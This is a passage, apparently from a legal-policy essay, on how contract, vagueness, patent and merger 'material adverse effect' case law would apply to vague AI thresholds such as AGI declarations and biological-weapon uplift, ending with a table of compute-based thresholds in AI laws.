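Just over four months after the Microsoft clause ended, OpenAI came close to declaring AGI. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. He finished with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Five days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

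If the October 2025 terms had still applied, the panel would first have had to decide whether OpenAI had declared AGI. Brockman was the company's president and was speaking at an official briefing, but he gave a personal opinion. According to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he was asked whether this was a formal declaration and replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger, calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He might have been more guarded if his remark could have cost Microsoft a fifth of OpenAI's revenue. A contract can avoid this dispute by requiring a signed notice that names the model.

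Huang's opinion would have helped the panel even less. His company, Nvidia, sold the processors that OpenAI used to train Astra. He had also announced AGI once already that year, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

Neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It concluded that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

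Each side could have cited some of Astra's results. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The score on another benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, depended heavily on the software that connected Astra to the test. "Outperform humans" also requires a comparison with people, which a percentage of completed tasks does not provide.

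The panel would also have needed to know which system it was judging. In the same week, OpenAI disclosed a proof concerning a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An internal model stronger than Astra had found the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and verify it. The charter refers to "systems", so OpenAI could have argued that the achievements of several models count together. Microsoft could have insisted that a single model do everything, because the 2019 contract refers to "a highly autonomous system".

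Even with these points settled, the verdict would have depended on the kind of definition the panel used. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definitions. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. Under economic definitions, which are closest to the charter's wording, it could not be decided without evidence that AI was replacing human labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and used evidence from before Astra, but a stronger model does not by itself show that AI is replacing human labour.

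A panel applying the charter's words would have needed something like a large sample of paid tasks, weighted by the wages people earn for them. Astra and experienced workers would have done the same tasks, and assessors would have judged the results without knowing which work was Astra's. OpenAI's benchmark results were no substitute for such a test. The panel would have had to refuse verification for lack of proof or invent its own test, and the losing company could then have argued that the experts had exceeded their authority.

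## When a court finds a term too vague to apply

An expert panel under the Microsoft terms would have had to rule on AGI however poor the definition was, but a judge can sometimes refuse to apply a definition that is too vague. American law has separate tests of clarity for contracts, statutes that carry penalties, and patents. The tests differ in how much clarity they require and in who loses when the wording is too vague.

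We can apply each test to the same threshold, under which a duty begins when a model "substantially increases the ability of non-experts to build a biological weapon". President Biden's executive order used similar words.

### Contracts

The terms of a contract must be reasonably certain. Under Section 33 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that many courts follow, terms need only be certain enough for a court to decide whether someone broke the contract and what the remedy should be. Davis reproduces the section's text in *Contracts in United States Common Law*.

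*Martin Delicatessen v. Schumacher* (1981), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Indefiniteness*, concerned a shop lease that the tenant could renew "at annual rentals to be agreed upon". The landlord demanded $900 a month. The tenant's appraiser thought $545.41 was fair, and the tenant wanted a court to set a reasonable rent. New York's highest court refused. Neither party had committed itself to a market rent, a reasonable rent or anyone else's decision, so a judge who picked a number would have been writing the lease. The court added that the term would have been definite enough if the lease had included a method for setting the rent or referred to an outside standard.

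Eight years later, the New York Court of Appeals in *Cobble Hill v. Henry & Warren* (1989) enforced a price term that also lacked a number. The owner of a Brooklyn nursing home had given a non-profit operator an option to buy the building at a price "determined by the Department" of Health under its applicable rules. No rule covered the sale price of real estate, so the department adapted its rules for reimbursing nursing homes, which start from a building's original cost, and arrived at $3,046,352. The owner called this confiscatory and argued that the term was too indefinite to enforce. Two lower courts agreed, but the Court of Appeals ordered the sale because the parties had agreed to let the department set the price and the department had shown that it could do so.

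The circumstances helped the buyer. The owner's president had needed the deal so that he could tell a judge, just before he was sentenced for grand larceny, that he had left the nursing home business. Having taken that benefit, the owner was in a weak position to call its own promise meaningless. The owner also tried and failed to have market value substituted for the department's figure. Parties who choose an outside measure are bound by the result, even when it measures something other than what one of them cares about.

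English courts draw a similar line. In *Hillas & Company Ltd v Arcos Ltd* (1932), a timber merchant had agreed to buy 22,000 standards (a measure of timber) of Russian softwood "of fair specification", with an option on 100,000 more the following year. The option did not specify kinds, sizes or qualities. The Court of Appeal found no contract, but the House of Lords restored an award of £30,000. The two companies had already traded for a season on similar terms without serious difficulty, and had set the price at 5% below an official list, according to isurv's *Hillas and Co Ltd v Arcos Ltd*.

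The Lords reached the opposite conclusion in *Scammell (G.) & Nephew Ltd v Ouston (H. C. & J. G.)* (1940), where the buyers of a van were to pay the balance "on hire purchase terms" over two years. Under hire purchase, a customer rents goods with an option to buy them. The expression was well known in business, but the arrangement took many forms. Viscount Maugham could not tell whether the seller or a finance company would provide the credit, what interest the buyers would pay, or what would happen if they defaulted. Four judges in the lower courts had thought there was a contract, so it is not easy to tell when a term is too vague.

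Courts enforce an otherwise vague term when it refers to an outside standard, because the judge then only has to find a fact, such as what a department decided or what a price list contained. The parties agreed to use that standard, so the answer still comes from their agreement. Without one, the judge has to choose the term for them.

Counsel for a financial adviser in the Court of Appeal's *Openwork Ltd v Alessandro Forte* (2018) offered a useful list of what can make an unstated amount certain:

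- a process, such as a decision by a third party;
- a formula;
- an objective standard, such as a named bank's interest rate;
- a power for one party to choose the amount.

He argued that his client's contract had none of them. The contract let a network of advisers take back "a percentage" of a commission if the investor withdrew money within three years. It listed the relevant factors but gave no formula. The trial judge inferred that the percentage fell in a straight line to zero over the three years. The law firm CMS reported that the Court of Appeal upheld the clause.

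Courts can sometimes fill in a missing term, even the event that triggers payment. In the UK Supreme Court's *Wells v Devani* (2019), an estate agent had told the seller of some flats that his commission was 2% plus tax, but not what event would make it payable. The court held that anyone would understand it to be due when the sale was completed. In 2025 the Court of Appeal used a reasonable or market price to fill in an "open price to be fixed" for a by-product of orange juice, according to *Liisa Lahti successful in Court of Appeal*, published by 3VB, the barristers' chambers that acted for the winner.

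Courts could save those terms by relying on common practice, because people know when estate agents get paid and goods usually have a market price. No similar practice establishes when an AI model becomes dangerous.

*Petze v. Morse Dry Dock*, an older New York case described in CALI's *Which Promises are Enforced?*, is closer to the problem of an AI threshold. An employer promised a worker 5% of its net profits, with the accounting method "to be agreed upon later" when the company's accounts had developed, but they never agreed on one. The court held that there was no contract while an essential element remained open, and that the worker could recover only the value of his work. A cloud contract that sets an exact pass mark but leaves the evaluation method until "the science matures" has the same defect. Adding "reasonably" may not help. Mondaq's *Court Of Appeal Holds Spa Earn Out Unenforceable*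 describes a 2018 English case in which an extended earnout (a later payment to the seller of a business) depended on a promise of consultancy services for a further period that the parties would "reasonably" agree. The court refused to enforce that promise.

The sample phrase would probably pass the contract test. The parties have committed to a standard, and a court can hear evidence about it, as it does with other words of degree such as "material". A party trying to get out of the contract would cite *Varney v. Ditmars* (1916), also in the CALI chapter, in which an architect had promised an employee "a fair share of my profits". The court thought this could mean anything from a nominal sum to a large part, depending on who was estimating it. The party could make the same objection to "substantially".

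The other party could reply that researchers measure this kind of help by comparing people who have a model with people who do not. New York courts will use professional practice to fill a gap. New York Appellate Digest's *Doctrine of Definiteness Was Properly Not Applied* reports that one court enforced a fee that only had to be "consistent with investment banking industry practice". But AI model testing, like hire purchase, may turn out to be one name for several different arrangements. A drafter can remove most of this risk by adding "as determined by" and the name of a willing institution. *Cobble Hill* suggests this could be enough even if the institution has to adapt its methods.

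### Statutes with penalties

US courts will refuse to enforce a law with penalties if it does not give fair notice of what it prohibits, or if it is so vague that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. This rule, called the void-for-vagueness doctrine, comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process.

The village of Hoffman Estates, Illinois, required a business licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop called Flipside challenged the ordinance before the village had enforced it. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the wording in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982). The shop had displayed books and magazines about illegal drugs close to pipes and coloured rolling papers, so it had ample warning that it needed a licence. The Court dismissed the danger of arbitrary enforcement as speculative.

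The opinion also explained why courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation. Such rules tend to cover a narrow subject, and companies have to plan, so a court can expect them to read the law beforehand. They can often ask the regulator what it means. Civil penalties do less damage than prison, and a law that punishes only those who know what they are doing is less likely to trap the innocent. Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* calls these categories blunt, but they suit frontier model developers unusually well, because those companies are few, have large legal departments, and talk to their regulators frequently.

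A court may apply the stricter vagueness test even to a civil law. In 2018 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a vague definition of violent crime that the government was using to deport a man. Deportation is a civil matter, but four of the justices thought it severe enough for the stricter test. SB 53's penalties are small for the companies it covers, so the case for applying that test to them is much weaker.

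The 2018 decision applied *Johnson v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2015. A federal statute imposed much longer sentences on people with illegal guns if they had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. One clause counted any crime that posed a "serious potential risk of physical injury" as a violent felony. Judges could not consider what the defendant had done, and instead had to picture the "ordinary case" of the crime and decide whether it was risky enough. The Court found the clause void because it combined two uncertainties, about what the ordinary case looked like and how much risk was required.

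The Court did not doubt the validity of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to "real-world conduct" (reproduced in Indiana Courts, 2015). So "substantially" alone is unlikely to make the sample phrase too vague. "The ability of non-experts" is a greater danger. A judge might have to imagine a typical non-expert, who could be a teenager or a chemistry graduate, and then imagine how far that person would get. Nobody can run the real experiment, so any test has to use a harmless substitute for the weapon, which adds more guesswork.

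But the model exists and people can test it, unlike the ordinary burglary in *Johnson*. A civil statute containing the sample phrase would therefore probably survive, especially against a developer whose own results showed a large effect. A criminal statute with the same words would be at more risk. A legislature could protect either one by defining the non-expert (for example, someone with no laboratory training after secondary school) and by punishing only developers that knew about the relevant results.

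An enforcer can also deny fair notice by changing how it interprets a rule and applying the new interpretation to earlier conduct. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, had long considered repetition important in deciding whether a programme was indecent. It then began acting against single swear words and brief nudity, including in programmes that had aired before the change. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the commission's decisions against Fox and ABC. The commission had not fined Fox, but Justice Kennedy wrote that a company should not have to depend on an agency's mercy, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations*.

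An AI developer could use this case if a regulator had publicly accepted the developer's reading of a threshold and then penalised it under a different reading. The case would do little for OpenAI in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because the Attorney General's silence falls far short of an established policy.

### Patents

A patent lets its owner stop everyone else from using an invention, so competitors need to know what the patent covers. The owner defines this in numbered sentences called claims. In *Nautilus v. Biosig Instruments* (2014), the Supreme Court considered a claim to a heart-rate monitor with two electrodes in a "spaced relationship" to each other, which didn't specify the distance. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, had been upholding claims unless they were "insolubly ambiguous". The Supreme Court found this too lenient and held that a claim must inform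 people skilled in the field about its scope "with reasonable certainty" when read with the rest of the patent and the record of its application.

The Federal Circuit then upheld the claim again under the new test. Both electrodes had to fit under one hand, which limited how far apart they could be, and a skilled reader could find by testing a spacing that cancelled the electrical noise from the user's muscles. A court can uphold a term of degree that has no number attached if the purpose of the device shows where the limits are.

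Later cases dealt with terms that gave a number but had no agreed way to measure it. The claim in *Teva v. Sandoz* covered a drug with a molecular weight of 5 to 9 kilodaltons. The drug was a mixture of molecules of different sizes, and chemists had three ways of calculating their average weight, which could give different figures for the same sample. In 2015 the Federal Circuit held the claim invalid because a skilled reader could not be reasonably certain which average it meant.

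It reached the same result that year in *Dow Chemical v. Nova Chemicals*, about a plastic that had to score at least 1.3 on a measure of how it stiffens when stretched. There were several ways to calculate the score, and the choice could determine whether a competitor's product infringed. Dow's expert used his own method. The court held that an expert's ability to pick a sensible method afterwards could not save the claim, because neither the patent nor the record of its application showed competitors which method to use.

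A patent does not have to spell out every measurement, however. In *Presidio Components v. American Technical Ceramics* (2017), the Federal Circuit upheld a claim about an electrical component even though the patent did not give the exact measurement procedure, because the general approach was well enough established for a skilled engineer to work out the steps.

The sample phrase would probably fail this test. Suppose researchers ask 200 people without laboratory training to complete a harmless task that stands in for building a weapon. Of the 100 who can use only the internet, five succeed. Of the 100 who also have the model, 12 succeed. The model has more than doubled the success rate, but the increase is only seven percentage points. Both calculations use the same data, much like the averages in *Teva*, and a lawyer could build a case on either. Another laboratory might instead ask biologists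 to grade the model's instructions, which could produce a third answer.

Patent law's test is a good standard for drafters, even though courts do not apply it to contracts or safety statutes, because it exposes a defect that the contract test misses. Even with an exact number, a clause such as "scores at least 60% on a test of biological weapons knowledge" would fail under *Dow* if the score depended on which questions the tester used, how many attempts the model had, or whether it could search the internet. The drafter has to name the method or show that the field has settled on one.

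### Choosing between two readings

Some disputes arise from ambiguity, where the words have two distinct meanings and the court has to pick one. In the sample phrase, "a model" could mean the product with its safety filters or the same model with the filters removed. A developer could pass on the first reading and fail on the second. The executive order settled this point in one sentence by covering models "even if" they came with technical safeguards, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* records. It also covered models that someone could easily modify to reach the dangerous level.

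If a contract leaves a term's meaning unsettled, a judge starts with the ordinary meaning of the words in the context of the whole document and gives technical words the meaning specialists give them. A party who relies on a trade usage must show that the trade follows it regularly enough for others to expect it, which may be difficult in a field as young as AI testing.

Outside evidence, such as drafts and emails from the negotiations, can show which meaning the parties had in mind. New York judges generally admit it only after finding an ambiguity in the document itself. California judges are more willing to look at it first, to see whether the words can have the meaning one party proposes. Emails between the parties that discuss tests on a version without filters would support the stricter reading of the sample phrase.

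If nothing else resolves the doubt, a court may read the words against the party that wrote them. The Supreme Court described this rule as a last resort in *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019). It has most force where one side drafted the contract and the other could only accept it, as with insurance policies. Companies that negotiate as equals often exclude it, as Amazon and OpenAI did. None of these techniques can determine how much of an increase is "substantial", because even the right reading of the term may have an unclear boundary.

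### A framework with one author

When a company writes a safety framework alone, there is no second party whose intentions a court could look for, so contract rules apply to the framework only through a purchase agreement or something similar. A customer with such an agreement could ask a court to read any ambiguity against the company, and would have a strong case if the customer had to accept the framework without changes.

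When California enforces a company's framework through SB 53, the company could argue that the duty to comply is too vague to support a penalty. Its claim that it lacked fair notice would be weak, because it chose the words and can replace them whenever it likes. Its claim that vague terms invite arbitrary enforcement would be stronger, because loose thresholds would let an Attorney General pursue one developer and ignore another that had behaved in the same way.

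A court cannot decide whether a company complied with its framework without interpreting the text, so it can consider ordinary meaning, technical meaning and outside evidence. The best evidence would often be how the company had classified earlier models, which could serve the same purpose as the first season's trading in *Hillas*. Private emails about what the drafters meant should help the company less, because the public and the regulator never saw them, but they could still hurt its case if they contradicted the reading it now defends.

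In contract law, courts can read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. That rule would have favoured the Midas Project in the dispute over "in conjunction with", because OpenAI wrote the table alone. But courts resolve serious doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, and some do the same with civil penalties. In a claim under SB 53, the company is both drafter and defendant, so the two rules favour opposite sides. The state would argue that the company's text is unclear but the statute's command to comply with it is not. This seems the better view, since otherwise a company could reduce its liability by writing badly.

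Patents are the closest parallel to frameworks, because one party writes the text and outsiders have to rely on it. An inventor who writes an unclear claim loses a right, but a court that refused to apply a company's unclear threshold would benefit the company by freeing it from a duty. A legislature that wants frameworks to be as clear as patents therefore has to penalise the unclear drafting itself, as New York may be able to do through its "in detail" requirement.

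## Words of degree: what merger cases say about "material"

After a court accepts that a word of degree is definite enough to apply, it still has to decide what degree meets the standard. American judges have done this with particular care for the word "material" in merger cases, where billions of dollars can depend on it.

### How the clause works

Months can pass between the day a buyer signs a merger agreement and the day it pays, often because regulators have to approve the deal. A material adverse change (MAC) clause lets the buyer withdraw if the target company's business worsens materially in the meantime. Many agreements use the phrase "material adverse effect" instead, and lawyers generally treat the two as the same.

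The clause starts with a general test, such as whether an event has a material adverse effect on the target's business, financial condition or operations. It then lists exceptions, which leave the buyer with risks that the seller cannot control, such as a recession, a war or a change in the law. Under many clauses, an excepted event still counts if it hurts the target disproportionately compared with others in its industry.

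Suppose a recession cuts a toymaker's profits by 40%. The exception for general economic conditions would normally keep the buyer in the deal. But if rival toymakers lost only 15%, the buyer can argue that the damage was disproportionate. Under some clauses, only the extra 25 percentage points then count.

The buyer has to prove that a MAC occurred. In Delaware, whose Court of Chancery hears many of these cases, the seller then has to prove that an exception applies, and the buyer has to prove any disproportionate effect.

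### A decline that lasts

Tyson Foods, the leading American chicken distributor, agreed in January 2001 to buy IBP, the largest beef distributor. After a hard winter, IBP's first-quarter earnings were 64% lower than a year earlier, and Tyson tried to withdraw. In *In re IBP, Inc. Shareholders Litigation* (2001), Vice Chancellor Leo Strine ordered Tyson to complete the purchase. IBP had also restated its accounts, but Strine held that this breached none of its promises, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Orders Specific Performance of Merger Agreement* (2001).

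Choi and Triantis (2010) point out in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* that the contract had no exceptions, and that Strine declined to read one into it for a general economic slowdown. He focused on the word "material" and read the clause as protecting Tyson from unknown events that threatened IBP's earning power in a "durationally-significant" way. A reasonable buyer of a whole company looks years ahead, and meat profits rise and fall with the supply of cattle, so one bad quarter was weak evidence of lasting harm.

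*Hexion v. Huntsman* (2008) settled more of the details. Hexion had agreed to buy Huntsman, another chemicals company, for $10.6 billion, and tried to back out after disappointing results. The two sides disagreed about how to measure those results. Vice Chancellor Stephen Lamb chose EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), because earnings per share depend partly on how a company finances itself. He compared each period with the same period a year earlier. He gave no weight to Huntsman's failure to meet its own forecasts, because it had not guaranteed them in the contract.

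By that measure, Huntsman's profit had fallen 3% in 2007, and even Hexion's estimate put the 2008 fall at 11%. Lamb looked for a decline "measured in years rather than months". He found no material change, so he did not have to decide whether the exceptions applied.

### Akorn: the first buyer to get out

Delaware judges had apparently never released a buyer from a merger agreement because of a "material adverse effect" before October 2018, according to Mintz's *Delaware Court Finds "Material Adverse Effect" Allows Buyer to Terminate Merger Agreement* (2018). That month, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster let the German company Fresenius Kabi abandon its $4.75 billion purchase of Akorn, an American generic drug maker. Soon after the companies signed in April 2017, competitors had started selling rival versions of Akorn's most important products, and its business had collapsed.

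| Quarter | Revenue, against a year earlier | Operating income | Earnings per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2017 | −29% | −84% | −96% |
| Third quarter of 2017 | −29% | −89% | −105% |
| Fourth quarter of 2017 | −34% | −292% | −300% |
| First quarter of 2018 | −27% | −134% | −170% |

A fall of more than 100% means a profit became a loss. The decline had lasted a year, and Laster saw no sign of it ending soon, because the new competitors were likely to stay. Akorn blamed conditions across the generic drug industry, which the contract excepted. Laster attributed most of the damage to competition against Akorn's own products, and found that Akorn had in any case suffered more than its peers.

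Fresenius also had a right to leave the deal if Akorn's promises about regulatory compliance were untrue and the consequences were materially adverse. Investigators had found widespread problems with the reliability of Akorn's laboratory data. Laster estimated that fixing these problems, including the cost of delayed products, would reduce Akorn's value by about $900 million, or 21% of the $4.3 billion that its shares were worth under the deal. He considered this material, but warned lawyers not to treat 21% or any other percentage as a fixed line. That December, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld his decision.

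Boston Scientific, a medical device maker, tried a similar argument the following year. It had agreed to buy Channel Medsystems, whose head of quality turned out to have stolen $2.6 million and falsified documents, including some sent to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But the FDA accepted Channel's plan to repeat the affected work and later approved its device. In *Channel Medsystems v. Boston Scientific* (2019), Chancellor Andre Bouchard ordered Boston Scientific to complete the purchase. Akorn and Channel had both given regulators unreliable data, but Channel could fix the problem quickly and cheaply.

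### The pandemic and after

*AB Stable v. MAPS Hotels* (2020) concerned the $5.8 billion sale of 15 American luxury hotels. The contract's MAC clause excepted "natural disasters or calamities" and did not mention pandemics. Laster held that COVID-19 was a calamity, so the buyer could not rely on the clause. The buyer could still back out of the deal because the seller had promised to keep running the hotels in the ordinary way, consistent with past practice, but had closed two of them and furloughed or laid off thousands of workers. Winning on that promise did not require the buyer to prove how badly the pandemic had damaged the business.

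The private equity firm Kohlberg lost in *Snow Phipps v. KCake* (2021) after trying to terminate its $550 million purchase of DecoPac, which supplies cake decorations to supermarkets, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court of Chancery Finds Pandemic Was Not an MAE* (2021). DecoPac's sales dropped sharply in the spring of 2020 but soon began to recover. The court found that the decline had not been durationally significant and that an exception covered it in any case, and ordered Kohlberg to complete the purchase. The buyer in *Level 4 Yoga, LLC v. CorePower Yoga, LLC* (2022) also had to complete its purchase, having itself directed the seller to shut its yoga studios before invoking the clause.

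Delaware judges remain strict with buyers who want to back out of a merger, including under other clauses. Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2025) reports that in March 2025 a Delaware court ordered Nano Dimension to buy Desktop Metal, even though Desktop Metal was approaching insolvency, because Nano had not made reasonable efforts to close.

A case from August 2025 shows what can happen when parties take the word "material" out of a contract. ISS had sold its cleaning business to JanCo for $80 million and promised that nothing with a material adverse effect had happened since a certain date. For compensation claims, a "materiality scrape" in the contract required a court to ignore words such as "material". JanCo sought compensation for a badly managed change of personnel software that had pushed up the cost of temporary workers. Whiteford's *Order Matters* warns that, depending on how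 a court applies the scrape, a seller may have to pay for problems far less serious than it expected.

In August 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery interpreted a different term of degree, "primary". Verisk, a data company, had agreed to buy AccuLynx for $2.35 billion. During the Federal Trade Commission's review, Verisk gave a wrong answer that concealed its discussions with another company, and the review ran past the contract's deadline. Verisk then tried to terminate, but the court held that it could not because it had caused the problem itself. According to Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery orders buyer to close $2.35 billion acquisition*, the test was whether Verisk's conduct was the "primary cause". This requires more than a material contribution, but a single act that sets off the regulator's opposition can be enough. "Primary" is easier to apply than "material" in one respect,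 because a judge only has to rank the causes, not decide how large each one was.

### What judges used instead of a percentage

The judges defined "material" from the point of view of a reasonable buyer who intends to own the company for years. A decline matters to such a buyer only if it lasts, and a loss shared by the whole industry is one of the ordinary risks of ownership. The judges considered the size of the decline in every case, but only in context. A 64% fall in quarterly earnings was not enough at IBP, while a 21% loss of value was enough at Akorn because it reflected the company's long-term worth.

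Whether a drop in earnings is material can depend on who the buyer is. In *Genesco v. Finish Line*, a Tennessee case that Choi and Triantis mention, the judge looked at the buyer's own plans. Finish Line needed Genesco's earnings to pay the interest on the debt that would fund the purchase, so even a brief drop could have hurt it. But the judge found that general economic conditions had caused the drop and that Genesco had not suffered disproportionately.

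Courts can apply a number if the parties give them one. In a 2004 Texas case, the contract set the threshold for an adverse effect at $50,000, and the court found that losing one customer exceeded it. The buyers of Goodman Global, a $2.65 billion company, could refuse to close if its 2007 EBITDA was below $255 million. Such thresholds are rare in large mergers, even though judges and practising lawyers have encouraged more precise wording for years.

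### Why merging companies keep the vague word

Choi and Triantis argue that vague wording can benefit both the buyer and the seller because it makes lawsuits expensive. The seller usually knows better than the buyer or a judge whether its business has deteriorated, and the cost of suing can lead the seller to act on that knowledge.

Suppose a buyer refuses to close, and the seller would gain $20 million by forcing it to. A lawsuit would cost the seller $8 million, and the court gets such cases right 70% of the time. If the business is sound, the seller can expect to recover $14 million on average, so it sues. If the business has collapsed, it can expect only $6 million, so it lets the buyer go. The seller therefore sues only when it deserves to win, even though the court often makes mistakes. In this example, that holds as long as the lawsuit costs between 30% and 70% of the amount at stake.

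A precise test has no such screen because it costs almost nothing to enforce. If the buyer may leave only when quarterly profit falls by 30%, a seller whose business is ruined but whose profit has fallen by 29% will hold the buyer to the deal. The same test would let the buyer abandon a healthy company after one terrible quarter. According to Choi and Triantis, a good screen also gives the seller a stronger reason to look after the business before closing. And a seller that agrees to a vague MAC clause shows some confidence in its company.

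The argument works only if the court's decision has some connection with the truth, the seller must pay for the lawsuit before it knows the result, and the cost is in the right proportion to the stakes. Parties can adjust that proportion with an exit fee, an arbitration clause or a rule about who pays the lawyers. Choi and Triantis do not compare vague MAC clauses with other ways of solving the same problems.

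They also consider simpler explanations. Vague terms take less time to negotiate, though a minimum profit figure would take only a line. Bankers often get paid only if the companies sign, and managers may have moved to another firm before any dispute, so neither has much reason to insist on precision. A party that asks for a detailed list of disasters may seem to expect one of them to happen. But the same parties negotiate exit fees in detail, which suggests they can discuss failure without much embarrassment.

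The economic model that Rinehart summarises suggests the opposite, since it explains imprecise contracts by the cost of drafting rather than the cost of a lawsuit.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Mythical Adverse Effect* (2023) makes the more practical objection that buyers often win a lower price by alleging a MAC, even when they would have no chance in court, because a public allegation damages the target's reputation. A seller with a good case may therefore settle, so the harm from a dispute can discourage the sellers that the screen is supposed to let through. The post attributes these price cuts to the presence of a MAC clause rather than its wording.

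Another objection to vague terms is the legal fees. Adams Drafting's *Some Thoughts on Akorn v. Fresenius* treats the *Akorn* opinion's 246 pages as an indication of what vagueness can cost. Choi and Triantis show that companies could benefit from a vague term, but habit and the incentives of contract drafters may explain its survival just as well.

### "Significant", "substantial" and "meaningful" in AI thresholds

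AI companies and governments use similar words, such as "substantially" in President Biden's executive order. OpenAI's framework sets the High level for biological weapons at "meaningful" help to novices. In version 2 of Anthropic's equivalent policy, the test was whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training.

Words of degree can be ambiguous as well as vague. Adams (2023), in *Material Is Ambiguous*, argues that lawyers use "material" to mean both "not trivial" and "important enough to change a decision". He would replace it with "non-trivial" or "dealbreaker", depending on which the drafter means. "Significant" also has a scientific meaning. A result is statistically significant if chance alone would be unlikely to produce it.

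The two meanings of "significant" can give opposite answers. In the earlier example of a trial with 200 people, the model more than doubled the success rate, but the result missed the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance because the groups were small. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the result would easily meet it. A developer that ran small trials could therefore claim that it had found no "significant" help.

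Deleting the word would be no better. If a threshold covered any help to a novice, a model that explained school chemistry might reach it, much as the materiality scrape exposed ISS to claims over minor problems.

The main lesson to take from the merger cases is to decide whose point of view counts. A biosecurity official might call an increase in risk significant when a software engineer would not, and a framework can specify which of them a judge should have in mind. A judge should also follow Lamb's insistence on like-for-like comparisons by comparing two models on the same test, with the same tools and the same number of attempts.

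The requirement of duration is a poor fit for AI capability thresholds, because one successful cyberattack can do lasting damage, while one bad quarter may mean little for a company. If a model completes an attack in 2% of independent attempts, a judge would be making a serious mistake to dismiss that rate as a blip, since an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about an 87% chance of at least one success.

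In a merger, the buyer usually bears the risk of a decline that hits the whole industry equally. If a court applied this idea to AI, a model's help with building weapons might not count as significant because rival models gave the same help, and every developer could make that excuse. OpenAI's framework partly avoids this problem by comparing the company's models with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline does not rise with each new release. But the framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

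Merger judges could also draw on audited accounts that companies had prepared under common rules for years before any dispute. AI developers have no equivalent record for most dangerous capabilities. Even with good accounts to work from, Delaware courts did not release a buyer until 17 years after *IBP*. AI companies release new models every few months, so they cannot wait for the courts to work out what "significant" means.

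Choi and Triantis's screen also fails when the state enforces a framework, because the screen works only if whoever decides whether to sue knows the truth. Under SB 53, the Attorney General makes that decision, but the developer has most of the information. High litigation costs would therefore discourage strong cases along with weak ones, and a trial with several expert witnesses could cost the state more than the $1 million it might win for a violation.

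A private contract could put the developer in the position of the merger seller. For example, a cloud provider could suspend service once it believed that a model gave "significant" help with weapons, and the developer would have to sue to restore the service. The developer would know whether its case was good, but it might sue even with a weak case if the service was valuable enough. If the service was worth $1 billion and a lawsuit cost $10 million, even a 2% chance of winning would give the developer a financial reason to sue.

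The biggest difference is which mistake does more harm. Delaware judges make MACs hard to prove because they want companies to honour signed deals. A buyer overpays for a company if a judge wrongly finds no MAC, but people may use an AI model to hurt others on a large scale if a judge wrongly finds that it has not reached a safety threshold.

The right standard of proof depends on how the harm from missing a dangerous model compares with the harm from restricting a safe one. If the first is nine times as great, the duty should apply once the probability of danger exceeds 10%, far below the "more likely than not" standard in ordinary civil cases. Restricting a safe model still deprives customers of a useful product and the developer of income, so a drafter should not set the required probability near zero without good reason.

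If a drafter copies "material" from a merger agreement, a judge may apply the strict standard from merger cases too. Scott and Triantis point out that parties can design their own rules of proof, so an AI clause could require the developer to prove that its model does not give significant help, a version of the rule-out standard. The clause could also provide that a dangerous ability counts even if the model shows it only occasionally, and that the developer is not excused because rival models give similar help.

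## Computing power, cost and other indirect measures

A legislator can avoid arguments about what "significant" means by basing the threshold on something countable. For AI, the usual choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives several reasons for using it. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and the total is easy to verify and difficult to manipulate. A developer can also estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. A large training run leaves cloud invoices and electricity bills that an auditor can inspect.

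### The thresholds

| Law | Training compute, in operations | Other conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | None, but the developer can contest the result | In force |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the main duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the main duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
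| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Over 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 |

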